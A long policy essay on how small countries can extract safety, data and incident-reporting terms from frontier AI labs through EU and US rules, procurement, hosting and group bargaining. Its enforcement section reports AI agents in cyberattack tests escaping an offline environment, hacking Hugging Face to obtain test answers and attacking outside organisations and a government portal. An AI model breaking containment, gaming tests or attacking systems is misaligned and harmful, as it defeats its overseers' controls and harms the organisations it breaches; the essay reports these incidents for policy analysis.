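Officials in a small country are safer quoting a lab's legally required compliance framework than its voluntary pledges. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped voluntary pledges to pause development if a model approached a danger threshold. A lab can also rewrite its compliance framework, but the new version must still meet the law's requirements, and OpenAI promises to publish an explanation of any material change within 30 days. A ministry can check for such changes once a month.

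### The Commission's first months of enforcement

The European Commission could not enforce these rules until 2 August 2026, although the AI Office had already held technical discussions with providers for a year. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*, the Commission can now fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, and can fine a company just for refusing to supply information.

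The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

In October the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had hacked other organisations. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some safety filters switched off, in a computing environment with no internet access. The models found a previously unknown weakness, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

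The European Commission may open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said it had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies. Legal experts doubt that the EU AI Act covers the two incidents at issue, because both happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks.

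How much a small country benefits from such a case depends on the outcome. If the Commission gets the labs to contain their agents better during tests, government websites outside the EU are also better protected, because a lab has no practical way to contain an agent only for Europe. If the Commission fines a lab, the EU keeps the money, and other countries benefit only if the fine makes the lab more cautious. If the research exemption holds, the case leads to neither better containment nor a fine.

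The Commission is also asking on behalf of its own people. It wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisations based in the EU, and nobody asked the same about Iceland or Barbados. Political support for enforcement isn't guaranteed either. In late November, civil society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). A country that relies on a larger regulator's rules has no vote on whether that regulator keeps enforcing them.

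### State laws in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report "critical safety incidents" to the state. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, has similar requirements, and Illinois has passed a comparable law.

These laws matter abroad because they apply to the labs at home, where fines are easy to collect. But they cover fewer models than the EU's rules do. California's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, while the EU presumes that models pose severe risks above 10²⁵. A lab that trains efficiently could therefore release a powerful model that only the EU's rules cover.

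Reporting deadlines also differ. The EU code allows 2 to 15 days, depending on the incident's severity, and then requires updates every four weeks. California allows 15 days and New York allows 72 hours, but both states require a report within 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury.

New York's law sets a stricter reporting deadline but covers a narrow set of incidents. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that California, New York and Illinois use the same four-part definition of an incident. Three parts require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that uses deception to subvert its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena think it is unclear whether the Hugging Face breach qualified, because nobody was hurt and the link to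 a catastrophe is remote.

Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of that breach under the AI Act. California law arguably did not require OpenAI to report it. A small country that copies New York's reporting deadline should therefore take the definition of an incident from another jurisdiction.

### The AI Act as one experiment among several

Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, doubts that the EU will set the world's standard for AI. Crum draws on Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin's idea of experimentalist governance, in which several governments face the same problem, don't know what works, try different rules and copy whatever seems to succeed elsewhere. No government is in charge, and the EU learns as much from others as they learn from it.

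Crum gives three reasons why AI differs from data protection, the usual example of the Brussels effect. The risks of AI are much less certain, so lawmakers can't simply update old rules. Companies may want regulation because it makes customers trust their products. And unlike the market for internet platforms, the AI market may not end up in the hands of a few giant firms. Crum adds that the AI Act is mostly procedural and leaves a lot open, which suits an experiment better than a finished standard.

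The argument about market concentration is weak for frontier models, which few companies make. The argument about uncertainty has held up better. California passed its law a month after Crum's article appeared, New York chose a shorter deadline, and Illinois reused California's definition. OpenAI's single framework for the EU and California suggests that the rules are similar enough for one document to satisfy both, although neither regulator imposed its version on the other.

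The two theories lead to different advice. If the EU sets the standard, as in the Brussels effect, a small country can wait for the benefits. If governments are experimenting, as in Crum's account, it should watch several of them and choose the best rule from each. It could also run its own experiment, such as testing safeguards in a language that no larger regulator covers, and offer the results in exchange for information. Anthropic's watermark fits the Brussels effect better, while incident reporting looks more like Crum's account, so an official has reason to follow both pieces of advice.

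### What reaches a small country unasked

Small countries benefit from a larger regulator's rule when a lab can't limit compliance to that regulator's jurisdiction. A change to the model or a document on a public website reaches everyone, but the lab can limit a notice, a payment or a setting to the place whose law requires it.

| What a larger regulator obtains | Does a small country get it unasked? |
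|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Yes |
| Decision not to release a dangerous model | Yes |
| Refusals trained into the model | Yes, though they may work less well in the local language |
| Watermark in Claude's text | Yes, but not the means to read it |
| Filter or setting outside the model | Only if the lab leaves it on everywhere |
| Feature built for an EU law | Often not |
| Notice of an incident | No |
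| Confidential safety report | No |
| Fine or compensation | No |

The watermark is an example of a partial benefit. It covers output from supported models wherever Anthropic offers Claude, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. However, only organisations that Anthropic approves can use the detector, so a school inspector in Fiji may be unable to tell that an essay is watermarked.

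Incident notices are the most serious gap. The *AI Safety Index* reports that OpenAI, in a survey in the first half of 2026, said no written policy required it to notify any outside body. Anthropic promises in its framework to report to authorities within legal deadlines, which doesn't help a country that has no such law. Google DeepMind says it aims to tell "appropriate government authorities" if a model poses an unmitigated risk to public safety, but Google would decide which authorities are appropriate.

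### Asking for the same treatment

An official from a small country can ask a lab to extend something it already does for a larger regulator, which spares the lab most of the cost and the worry about setting a precedent.

Documents are the easiest thing for a small country to request. OpenAI has a form that EU customers can use to request the model documentation required by the AI Act. A local company that sells to Europe may already qualify, and a ministry can ask OpenAI to accept the same form from its own public bodies. Anthropic also lets regulators apply for its watermark detector, and its page doesn't say they have to be European, so a small country's privacy commissioner or examinations board should apply.

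The reports that labs send to the AI Office are harder to get. Christoph proposes that the office require a standard summary in each one, so that a regulator in another country could read it without commissioning new tests. The summary would state which model version the evaluators tested, what access they had, how they tried to bring out its abilities, which statistical tests they used and which hazards they covered. Christoph argues that this best suits countries that import AI. An official could reasonably write to a lab and ask for these five items before the EU adopts the idea.

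Arnold and Llerena point out that the AI Act also creates an official channel by letting the Commission share confidential information with non-EU countries that sign a confidentiality agreement. The Act refers to those countries' regulatory authorities, so a government without an AI regulator would first have to name an existing body, such as its communications regulator. That body would need secure storage and someone able to understand the reports. A country of 300,000 people might do better to join a neighbour's agreement or ask only for summaries.

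The official can ask the lab to report incidents by the shortest deadline it already faces. The letter might read: "If you report an incident to the EU, California or New York and it affects our residents or public systems, please send us the same report on the same day." Copying in one more address takes the lab almost no extra work. OpenAI's framework provides for such arrangements, because the company says it will consider its voluntary commitments, as well as the law, when deciding whom to tell about an incident.

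That wording would still miss incidents that no larger regulator requires the lab to report, so the official should add unauthorised access to any government system, whatever the damage. Counted from when OpenAI recorded the breach of Australia's Medicare portal, a 15-day limit would have brought its email forward by two weeks, and a 72-hour limit by 26 days.

Getting the same settings that a lab offers elsewhere takes more research. An official has to find out what the lab has switched on for Europe or California, such as a stricter filter or a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and request those specific features. A short test with accounts in the official's own country and in one of those places can reveal the differences. A lab that refuses has to explain why its users in one country deserve less protection than those in another, which is awkward to do in public.

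Companies sometimes extend European settings to neighbouring countries without being ordered to. When Meta introduced a paid version of Facebook and Instagram without advertising in November 2023, it offered the choice in the EU, Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Switzerland. Switzerland has about nine million people, belongs to neither the EU nor the EEA, and had not ordered Meta to offer it. Meta probably found it simpler to treat the region as one market. A small Pacific island is not part of such a region, so it is less likely to benefit in this way.

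### Norway and Meta

Meta made that offer partly because of Datatilsynet, the data protection authority of Norway, a country of five and a half million people. Datatilsynet objected to Facebook and Instagram's use of behavioural advertising, which uses records of what people do to choose which advertisements they see. The GDPR required Meta to have a valid legal basis for using the data this way. Ireland's regulator was responsible for Meta because the company has its European headquarters in Dublin, but Datatilsynet thought the Irish process was too slow.

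The GDPR allows any national data protection authority to take urgent measures on its own territory for up to three months. On 14 July 2023 Norway's authority, Datatilsynet, used this power to ban Meta's behavioural advertising in Norway unless users consented. The ban took effect on 4 August, with a penalty of one million kroner (about US$100,000) for each day that Meta failed to comply. Meta asked an Oslo court to suspend the order and lost in September.

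A daily penalty of that size was trivial for Meta, and the ban was going to expire on 3 November. Datatilsynet therefore asked the European Data Protection Board, which includes all the national authorities, to make the ban permanent and extend it to the whole EEA. The board agreed on 27 October, 105 days after the Norwegian order. It told the Irish regulator to ban Meta from relying on its existing legal grounds for such advertising in all 30 countries.

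Norway had two advantages that most small countries lack. As an EEA member, it could make a request that the European Data Protection Board had to answer. It could also base its urgent case against Meta on earlier decisions by others. In January 2023, Ireland had fined Meta €390 million over its advertising after the board overruled the Irish regulator's more lenient view. The EU's highest court then ruled against Meta's legal arguments ten days before Datatilsynet, Norway's data protection authority, acted.

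The result was also less than privacy campaigners wanted. Meta let users either accept personalised advertising or pay about €10 a month on the web. The European Commission found that this choice broke the Digital Markets Act and fined Meta €200 million in April 2025. Datatilsynet got the old practice banned across the EEA, but it could not control what Meta replaced it with.

A country outside the EEA can't force a larger regulator to respond, so its evidence has to be useful to the regulator. The best time to send evidence is while a case is open. A ministry that received one of OpenAI's warnings about its agents could send the warning and its own server logs to the AI Office, because a pattern across several countries would make it harder for a lab to describe a breach as a single accident during research.

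The file should also show a connection with the larger regulator's territory. The agent may have passed through a server in Germany, or the data may include records of French tourists. Local companies can help too, because the AI Act gives firms that build products on a general-purpose model the right to complain to the AI Office. A software company in Mauritius that sells such a product in the EU may therefore have a clearer way to complain than its own government has.

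Some small governments can also work through a state that has a seat on the European board. Curaçao, which is outside the EU but belongs to the Kingdom of the Netherlands, could ask the Dutch data protection authority to look at its evidence. The authority would probably need to find affected people in the EU before it could act, so it would help for the official in Curaçao to look for them first.

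## Bargaining as a buyer, a host or a group

A government that cannot regulate a lab may still have something the lab wants. Without an AI law, it can buy the lab's product for schools and offices, offer a site and electricity for a data centre, or combine its market with other countries' markets. A lab that signs a contract also agrees to be bound by it, which a foreign company does not do when it is fined. But the lab can refuse to sign, so the government can get only the terms the lab will accept in exchange for its offer.

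### Estonia's schools programme

OpenAI helped to build a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia, a country of about 1.4 million people. The ordinary ChatGPT will write an essay about Greek gods on request, but the app made for Estonia's AI Leap programme first asks what the essay is for. According to *AI Leap*, a case study on Apolitical, a website for public servants, the programme continuously tests the app against 19 criteria written by Estonian educational psychologists, such as whether it asks students to explain their reasoning, and adjusts it where it falls short. The app replies only in Estonian, except in language lessons. AI Leap also insisted that the app recognise warning signs in a conversation and direct the student to Estonian support services.

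The clearest binding terms concern data. OpenAI and Google both had to sign agreements with Estonia's government before schools could use their products. The agreements bar them from training models on student data and require them to keep the data in agreed data centres, as The Innovator's *Estonia's AI Leap* reports. OpenAI already excludes its education customers' data from training by default, so this clause probably changed little for OpenAI in practice. But the company now needs Estonia's consent to drop that protection, which it could otherwise do by changing its own policy.

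None of these changes required training a new model. AI Leap's own team refines the instructions that the app gives the model, according to GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*. Safeguards for teenagers have taken more persuasion. Ivo Visak, who runs the programme, noticed that students use the tools like diaries, mixing schoolwork with personal troubles, and an American emergency number does not help them. Visak said in the spring of 2026 that AI Leap was still "pushing" its partners to provide localised versions of their rules for under-18s.

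Estonia got this on a small budget. The pilot year cost €4 million, which covered more than software, and half of it came from private partners such as the telecoms company Telia. But Estonia had advantages that most countries of its size lack. EU privacy law supported its demands on data, and it negotiated with more than one supplier, including the French company Mistral, whose product was not ready. Estonia was also OpenAI's first government customer for ChatGPT Edu, the education version, and the country's reputation for digital government made it a good advertisement. Countries that sign later will be worth less to OpenAI as a showcase.

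Buying changes only the product the government buys, which limits its influence. Students can still use the ordinary ChatGPT at home. By March 2026, 7,700 of roughly 20,000 eligible students had activated the app, and just under half of those used it each week. They rated it 3.07 out of 5 in a survey with 182 responses, according to *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of a report by OpenAI. No one knows yet whether the app helps students learn. The University of Tartu is running a randomised trial with Stanford and OpenAI, but OpenAI's November report contained no learning results.

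Estonia also had to change its own law. Schools had planned to start using the app in September 2025, but Estonia had no rules on protecting minors' data in such tools (ERR News, *Students may not be interested in using AI developed with state participation*). Parliament amended the law in December, and students got access in late January. A ministry should check for such gaps before it agrees a timetable with a supplier.

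### Iceland's language data

Iceland, with about 400,000 people, got a lab to change how it trained a frontier model, although the earlier cost analysis would put this far out of the country's reach. In May 2022 Iceland's president and culture minister led a delegation to American technology companies and offered them a large, government-funded collection of Icelandic text, recordings and software for free.

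The visit led to a collaboration between OpenAI and Miðeind, an Icelandic software company. Miðeind organised 40 volunteers to help train GPT-4. The model produced four answers to each prompt, and the volunteers picked the best. The Icelandic government's *Head start for Icelandic* called Icelandic the first language other than English to feature in GPT-4's development. In one example from OpenAI, ChatGPT said Donald Duck has the same name in Icelandic, while GPT-4 gave the correct name, Andrés Önd. GPT-4 still made grammatical mistakes, so Iceland kept supplying material. According to *The Icelandic Approach* (2024), from Iceland's Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs, the country had provided more than four billion words by September 2024, along with tests that showed gradual improvement, and OpenAI had used the data in every model since GPT-4 Turbo.

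Iceland succeeded because it asked OpenAI for a better product and did much of the work itself. OpenAI gained a test case for improving its models in small languages. A country that wants a lab to stop its model from doing something has less to offer, because the lab takes on an expense and gains nothing.

Small countries can still use Iceland's approach for some safety demands. Few people at a lab would notice if a model refused dangerous requests less reliably in a small language. A ministry could supply several hundred test prompts in the local language with examples of good and bad answers, including what a chatbot should tell a suicidal teenager. Iceland was preparing something similar in 2024, a campaign for the public to help identify toxic and biased text.

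The method is slow, though. Iceland's parliament passed its resolution on the language in 2014, and the main programme ran from 2019 to 2023. The government also had to reassure authors, so it agreed with the writers' union to break book manuscripts into fragments of about 500 words, shuffle them, and normally leave out the author's name. This was meant to let a model learn the language without reproducing a book. Because Iceland published its data under open licences, it can't threaten to withdraw them, but any lab can use them, including labs that never answered Iceland's letters.

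### Publicity and secrecy in Iceland and Malta

In November 2025 Anthropic announced a project to give Icelandic teachers access to Claude. Euronews (2025) quoted the company's description of it as "one of the world’s first comprehensive national artificial intelligence education pilots". ETUCE, a European federation of teachers' unions, found this misleading. Its *Iceland’s AI Pilot in Education* describes the project as a voluntary six-month experiment with about 7% of teachers in primary and secondary schools, of whom roughly 260 used Claude and 300 used Google's Gemini.

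Anthropic evidently valued a national announcement even when the project behind it was small. A joint press release with a minister costs the government nothing and gives it leverage, so officials should agree to one only after the lab has accepted the government's terms on safety and data.

In May 2026 Malta gave OpenAI an even better announcement, an agreement the company called a world first (OpenAI 2026). Citizens who complete an online course by the University of Malta get a year of ChatGPT Plus free. They can choose Microsoft's Copilot instead (Thian, *Malta first in the world to roll out free premium AI access*), so Malta does not depend on one supplier. By early November about 32,000 people had finished the course. If all of them had chosen ChatGPT, their subscriptions would be worth about $7.7 million at the usual price of $20 a month. On the per-person assumptions used earlier,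 a country of Malta's size would normally bring the lab about $2 million a year.

Nobody outside the government can judge what Malta got for that. OpenAI's announcement mentions no terms on safety or data, and the responsible minister, Silvio Schembri, refused to publish the agreement because it contained commercially sensitive information. Illum's *Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma’ OpenAI minħabba informazzjoni kummerċjalment sensittiva* reported that Schembri offered to show it in confidence to the opposition member who had asked for it. Other small countries therefore can't copy any good clauses in it, and a government that knows only its own deal has to negotiate with a lab that knows the terms of them all.

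The free year will also leave Malta in a weaker bargaining position when it ends, because thousands of users will want to keep a service they have got used to. Malta should therefore ask for any change before the first subscription starts.

### Memoranda that bind nobody

Governments and labs often sign memoranda of understanding, which look like contracts but usually create no legal duty. The Australian Government's (2026) memorandum with Anthropic is "not intended to have legal effect". Its safety section provides for technical exchanges with Australia's AI Safety Institute. In its own announcement, Anthropic (2026) promised to share findings with the institute and added A$3 million in partnerships with Australian research institutions. The memorandum contains no duty to report incidents, and it did not require Anthropic's later search of its records for breaches of Australian government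 systems.

Britain's agreements are similar. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is "voluntary, not legally binding". Its most useful passage, on sharing technical information about models' abilities and risks, lists things the collaboration "may include". The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* has the same disclaimer. Anthropic's memorandum with Rwanda consists largely of company help, including training and free programming access for government developers and support for the health ministry, according to Anthropic.

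A memorandum can still be worth signing. Britain and Australia have institutes whose staff can study what a lab shares, and a memorandum gives them a reason to contact the lab. A country without such an institute would benefit less from the same memorandum, unless it arranged for a friendly country's institute to study the material on its behalf.

Australia's text also gives Anthropic no preference in procurement, grants or regulatory decisions. Small governments should copy this clause, because it meant the government gave up nothing in those areas. A ministry that wants one firm promise could attach a short binding annex that names a contact and sets a deadline for reporting incidents, and leave the rest as a statement of intent.

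### Clauses worth asking for

AI Leap commissioned and published a list of 12 risks in Estonia's programme, drawn up by researchers at the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics. They include a price rise that burdens the state budget, a service failure, and a supplier whose product conveys values at odds with those of the Estonian state. Each of these can be addressed in a contract clause. The table adds other clauses based on the cases in earlier sections.

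| Subject | What to ask for |
|---|---|
| Incidents | Notice within 72 hours to a named official if the lab's agents enter any public system without permission, even if the agent has nothing to do with the purchased service |
| Testing | The right to test each new version in the local language before schools or hospitals receive it, and to publish the results |
| Versions | The same models and safeguards as government customers in the United States or the EU, at the same time |
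| Data | No training on users' conversations, and storage in agreed places |
| Local safeguards | Local crisis numbers and age settings for everyone in the country, including people with free accounts |
| Price and supply | A limit on yearly increases and a guaranteed level of service |
| Exit | Twelve months' notice before the lab withdraws, a copy of the data in a usable format, and the right to leave after a serious incident |
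| Openness | Permission to publish everything except prices |

OpenAI itself advises governments to commission independent evaluations that the supplier can't veto, according to the Korean summary of its education report. An official can quote that advice when negotiating the testing clause. The clause on free accounts is the most ambitious, because it extends the contract beyond the product the government is paying for. It is also the one that would reach most teenagers.

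American courts hear claims for breach of contract, so a contract avoids the problem that defeated many of the fines described earlier. If the parties agree to arbitration, courts in more than 170 countries can enforce the result under a 1958 convention. The government can also withhold payment. Suppose that in the country of five million people, public bodies account for $3 million of the $10 million a year that the lab earns from business customers. If the contract lets them hold back a third until the lab delivers the age settings, a lab that doesn't deliver is certain to lose $1 million. That equals the expected cost of the $10 million fine in the earlier model.

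Many small governments buy AI through Microsoft or a local reseller and have no contract with the lab. They can require the reseller to obtain the same promises from the lab, though a reseller with one small customer will struggle to do so. They can also buy on terms that a much larger buyer has negotiated. In September 2026 the US government agreed terms with OpenAI that waive a licence fee of $15 per user per month and halve the price of usage. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* extends the same offer to state, local and tribal governments, some of which serve only a few thousand people.

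### Data centres, cheap power and supply chains

A country can also bargain with the land, cooling, permits and, above all, electricity that labs need for their data centres. Norway and Iceland have cheap renewable power, Paraguay has a large surplus from its dams, and the Gulf states have gas, sunshine and money to invest. Most small islands lack these advantages. A 100-megawatt data centre running at full power all year uses about 876 gigawatt-hours, roughly as much electricity as the whole of Barbados.

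Countries with spare electricity often underestimate how much a discount on it is worth. At a site of that size, a discount of one US cent per kilowatt-hour saves the company about $8.8 million a year. The age check in the earlier example cost $2 million. A government offering such a discount could require the age check, incident notices and test access in return, and the company would still save much more than it spent.

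A host country's bargaining position improves once a data centre is built. Before construction, the company can choose another country with enough electricity. Afterwards, it can't move the buildings and cables. Economists have long described this pattern in mining and oil, where governments often renegotiated after foreign firms had committed their money. The data centre also gives a court something to seize, whereas the lab in the hypothetical country had nothing there to seize. But chips lose value within a few years, so a company in a dispute can stop replacing them and let the site run down.

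Hosting has two further weaknesses. The lab often rents the computers from another company, such as Microsoft or a specialist operator, so that company owns whatever a court could seize and may have no say over how a chatbot treats children. Planned sites may also be delayed or never built. OpenAI paused its British data centre project, Stargate UK, in April 2026, citing industrial electricity prices more than four times those in America and an unfavourable regulatory environment around copyright, according to The Next Web (2026). A government that had weakened its rules in return for such a site would have been left with the weaker rules while the project was on hold. Safety conditions should therefore apply from the day of signing, while tax breaks and cheap power should start only when the site does.

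Positions in the supply chain give countries more leverage but are much rarer. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes how Europe, Japan and South Korea supply the machines, materials and memory that the American chip industry needs. Hardly any country under ten million people holds a comparable position. Brookings advises countries with such positions against using them to apply pressure, since that would invite a confrontation. These positions help in disputes between governments over access to models, but a government is unlikely to restrict chip-making equipment over a problem such as a missing age check.

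### Whether a country needs a bottleneck

Anton Leicht's *Import Imperatives* describes three levels of risk for countries that import frontier AI. The exporter may raise prices or supply a weaker version, cut back a customer's supply because it wants the computing power for something else, or end access altogether. Contracting with several suppliers protects well against the first risk but much less against the others, because nobody can stockpile AI and an exporter can always claim a shortage. Leicht argues that to get good terms, middle powers need to use their positions in supply-chain bottlenecks aggressively and negotiate jointly. This implies that a country with no bottleneck and no partners has little leverage.

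Estonia has no significant bottleneck, but it still got a modified product. California, a large customer with about 39 million people and its own law on frontier models, got discounts. *OpenAI follows Anthropic with a discounted ChatGPT deal for California* (Constantin, 2026) reports that state agencies will pay no per-user fee for ChatGPT Enterprise and half price for usage, months after a similar deal for Claude. Neither these discounts nor the federal terms are evidence that large purchases make a lab more cautious about its models.

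Leicht's argument is strongest on guaranteed supply. The American export controls mentioned earlier barred only foreign nationals, according to Brookings, but Anthropic suspended two models for everyone because it could not check nationality in real time. No customer's contract could have prevented that, and an exit clause would have helped only with refunds and notice. A country of five million should therefore use its purchases to obtain product changes that are easy for the lab to make, and keep a fallback for essential services, such as an openly published model that a local firm has already tested.

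### Ten countries with one demand

Of these methods, only group bargaining could help a country with no special advantages change a lab's financial calculation. In the earlier model, the lab ignored the country of five million because an age check cost $2 million and the expected fine was only $1 million.

Now suppose ten such countries make the same demand. The lab builds the age check once, still for $2 million, but its expected fines come to $10 million. It complies, and no country has to threaten a block. The result is fairly robust, because each of the ten needs only a 2% chance of collecting its $10 million fine to make compliance cheaper, while a single country acting alone needs a 20% chance.

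Bargaining as a group has its full effect only if the countries make identical demands. If the lab must spend $500,000 adapting the system for each country after the first, its total cost rises to $6.5 million. That equals the earlier estimate of what a precedent would cost the lab, but when all ten countries ask at once, the precedent is no longer a reason to refuse any of them.

A change in training that costs $50 million is harder to obtain. The lab would not leave all ten countries over it, because that would cost $180 million a year, but fines alone would not persuade the lab to make the change. The countries would have to be ready to block the service, which would cost the lab $9 million per country over six months.

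| Countries that hold firm | Expected fines | Cost of one identical age check | Cost if adapted for each country | Chance of a joint block at which the training change becomes cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $10m | $2m | $6.5m | 44% |
| 7 | $7m | $2m | $5m | 68% |
| 4 | $4m | $2m | $3.5m | never |
| 1 | $1m | $2m | $2m | never |

Four countries are enough to get the age check. Even ten could get the training change only if the lab believed there was at least a 44% chance that all of them would cut off their own citizens. On the earlier assumptions, a six-month block costs the free users in one country about $26 million, so the ten countries would cost their own people about $260 million to cost the lab $90 million. A sensible group would leave the training change to the EU.

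The same calculation helps smaller countries that bargain as a group. The lab would rather leave any one country of half a million people than spend $2 million on it, but ten such countries together are as large a market as one country of five million. The Caribbean Community's members other than Haiti have a little over seven million people. On the same assumptions, they would bring the lab about $26 million a year, though lower incomes in several of them would reduce that.

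### Existing groups

Very few small states take part in the forums where governments discuss AI. As noted earlier, a UN advisory body found in its 2024 final report that 118 countries took part in none of seven major AI initiatives outside the UN. These included the OECD's AI principles and the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits. Only the G7 members took part in all seven.

The Forum of Small States is the obvious place to organise, since it has 108 members. In 2024 its digital arm published an *AI Playbook for Small States*, which Singapore and Rwanda prepared. The playbook collects members' experience with AI strategies, training and limited budgets. It is useful to an official starting from nothing, but it contains no common demands for the labs. The Forum is also informal and cannot bind its members.

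Governments with technical institutes have their own group, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 under another name. Its ten founding members include Kenya and Singapore, the only one of the ten with fewer than ten million people. In 2025 the network reported that, in a joint test of two models in ten languages, including Malay and Kiswahili, safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English. The developers had published both models for download, so the testers didn't need a lab's permission.

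Shared testing of this kind could support a joint demand, because a lab finds it harder to dismiss the same failure in ten languages than in one. A country that isn't a member could offer translated prompts and a few native speakers to score the answers, which would cost far less than running an institute.

Small states have bargained jointly with foreign companies in other fields. Nine Eastern Caribbean governments and territories have bought medicines through a common service since the 1980s, at lower prices than they would pay separately. This works partly because the members' shared central bank handles payments, so suppliers trust that they will be paid. Eight Pacific countries agreed to sell foreign tuna fleets a limited number of fishing days at a common minimum price. Their income from these sales rose from about $60 million in 2010 to roughly $500 million a year by the end of the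 decade.

The Pacific countries controlled access to fish the fleets needed, since a large share of the world's skipjack tuna swims in their waters and the fleets couldn't fish for it elsewhere. No group of small states controls anything a lab needs as badly. The medicines service is the better model for small states dealing with labs, because its members have only their purchases to bargain with.

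### Why groups are rare

Each country has a reason to leave the bargaining to others. If nine countries get a lab to change how it trains its models, a tenth benefits without offending anyone. Its absence also makes little difference, because the required chance of a block rises only from 44% with ten members to 51% with nine. If several countries reason this way, the group shrinks until it fails.

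Free-riding is less of a problem with an age check, because the lab can switch it on only in member countries. A country outside the group would have to ask for it separately. Groups should therefore begin with demands that a lab can meet for members alone, which cost less and give each country a reason to join.

Rivalry over investment is harder to remove. A lab can offer one member a research office or a discounted schools programme, and that member may lose interest in the joint letter. Even EU members, which share a budget and a court, compete over where data centres go, whose company leads and who gets the jobs, according to Brookings.

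Differences in national law also make it harder for a group to bargain. One country may define a child as anyone under 13, another as anyone under 18, and a third may have no law that supports the demand. The lab can then reasonably say that it faces several demands instead of one. The group could solve this by asking for a range of age settings that each member switches on according to its own law.

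Larger powers may also object to a buying group. The United States leads Pax Silica, an alliance on AI supply chains with 24 signatories. In a draft letter that Reuters reported in August 2026, the State Department wrote that recipients could not combine the alliance with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with its own. Reuters could not establish whether the letter would be sent, and Brookings thinks China's rival organisation was the immediate target. A buying group for small countries is an unlikely target, but it would help its members to describe it, accurately, as a purchasing arrangement.

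A group can protect itself against members backing out by making their promises conditional, as in the many treaties that take effect only after a set number of ratifications. Each government would sign the same two-page demand, and the group would send it to the labs only once four had signed. A government waiting to see what the others did could then sign without risking having to face a lab alone. Neighbours with similar laws and a shared language are the most likely to get four signatures. They could first ask for something the labs already provide elsewhere, such as the incident notices owed to the EU, and use the same office and text for the next request.

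## Preparing for retaliation and objections at home

The cost estimates so far leave out retaliation by the lab's home government and objections within the country. A lab can complain to its home government, which can impose tariffs, refuse visas and call foreign officials to testify. People inside the country may also object. In Nepal in 2025, anger at a block on social media brought down the government.

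### Tariffs and trade agreements

The Trump administration treats many foreign rules for American technology companies as trade barriers, whether the rules raise money or protect users. In September 2026 the White House criticised Australian draft rules on switching off algorithmic feeds. It grouped the fines in those rules with digital services taxes, which are levies on large online companies' local revenue (Stan, 2026, *White House warns Australia over social media algorithm rules carrying A$109M fines*). Recent disputes of this kind have had different outcomes.

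| State | What Washington objected to | What it threatened or did | What the state did |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand (5 million people) | Planned digital services tax | Threatened tariffs on countries with such taxes | Dropped the bill in May 2025 |
| Canada (about 40 million) | Digital services tax | Broke off trade talks in June 2025 | Cancelled the tax two days later |
| Malaysia (35 million) | Charges on platforms and cloud firms, among other trade complaints | Threatened a 25% tariff, then set 19% | Gave up the charges and kept its online-safety rules |
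| Indonesia (over 280 million) | Payments to news publishers, among other trade complaints | Threatened a 32% tariff, then set 19% | Agreed not to require the payments |
| Brazil (over 210 million) | Court orders to platforms and the trial of a former president | Imposed a 50% tariff and sanctions on a judge | Kept the orders, and Washington later lifted the sanctions and some tariffs |
| Australia (27 million) | Rules on algorithmic feeds | Criticised them in public | Passed its online-safety law with higher fines |

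New Zealand is the only small country among these examples, and it backed down before the United States had singled it out. Its government said it preferred an international agreement on taxing these companies, so the threat of retaliation may not have been its only reason for backing down.

The governments that gave way mostly gave up money and kept their safety rules. In its October 2025 trade agreement, Malaysia promised not to impose digital services taxes that discriminate against American companies, and not to make American platforms and cloud providers pay into a domestic fund. It also promised to consult Washington before signing a digital trade agreement with another country that would endanger essential American interests. Malaysia still blocked Grok less than three months later. A levy, such as the one Australia introduced for news, is therefore likely to cause more trouble than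 an age check.

Signing such an agreement protects a country less than it seems to. Indonesia signed its agreement on 19 February 2026, and the next day the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind the tariffs did not authorise them. In November the US trade office found that excess manufacturing capacity in 14 economies burdened American commerce (USTR, 2026). The list includes Indonesia and Malaysia, as well as Singapore and Switzerland, according to EconoTimes' *USTR Proposes Tariffs on 14 Economies as Markets Slide* (2026). *New Section 301 tariffs target China, EU and 12 other trade partners* (Almazora, 2026) reported that the proposed duties could start in January and that federal courts had cut down the tariff programme twice in 2026.

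These findings rest on Section 301 of a 1974 trade act, which lets the trade office respond to foreign practices it considers unreasonable. They don't concern digital rules, but the same power can be used against technology rules. President Trump has said the United States will investigate the EU's trade practices over what he calls unfair fines on technology companies, according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026). Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs* describes a further threat against EU members that plan new digital services taxes.

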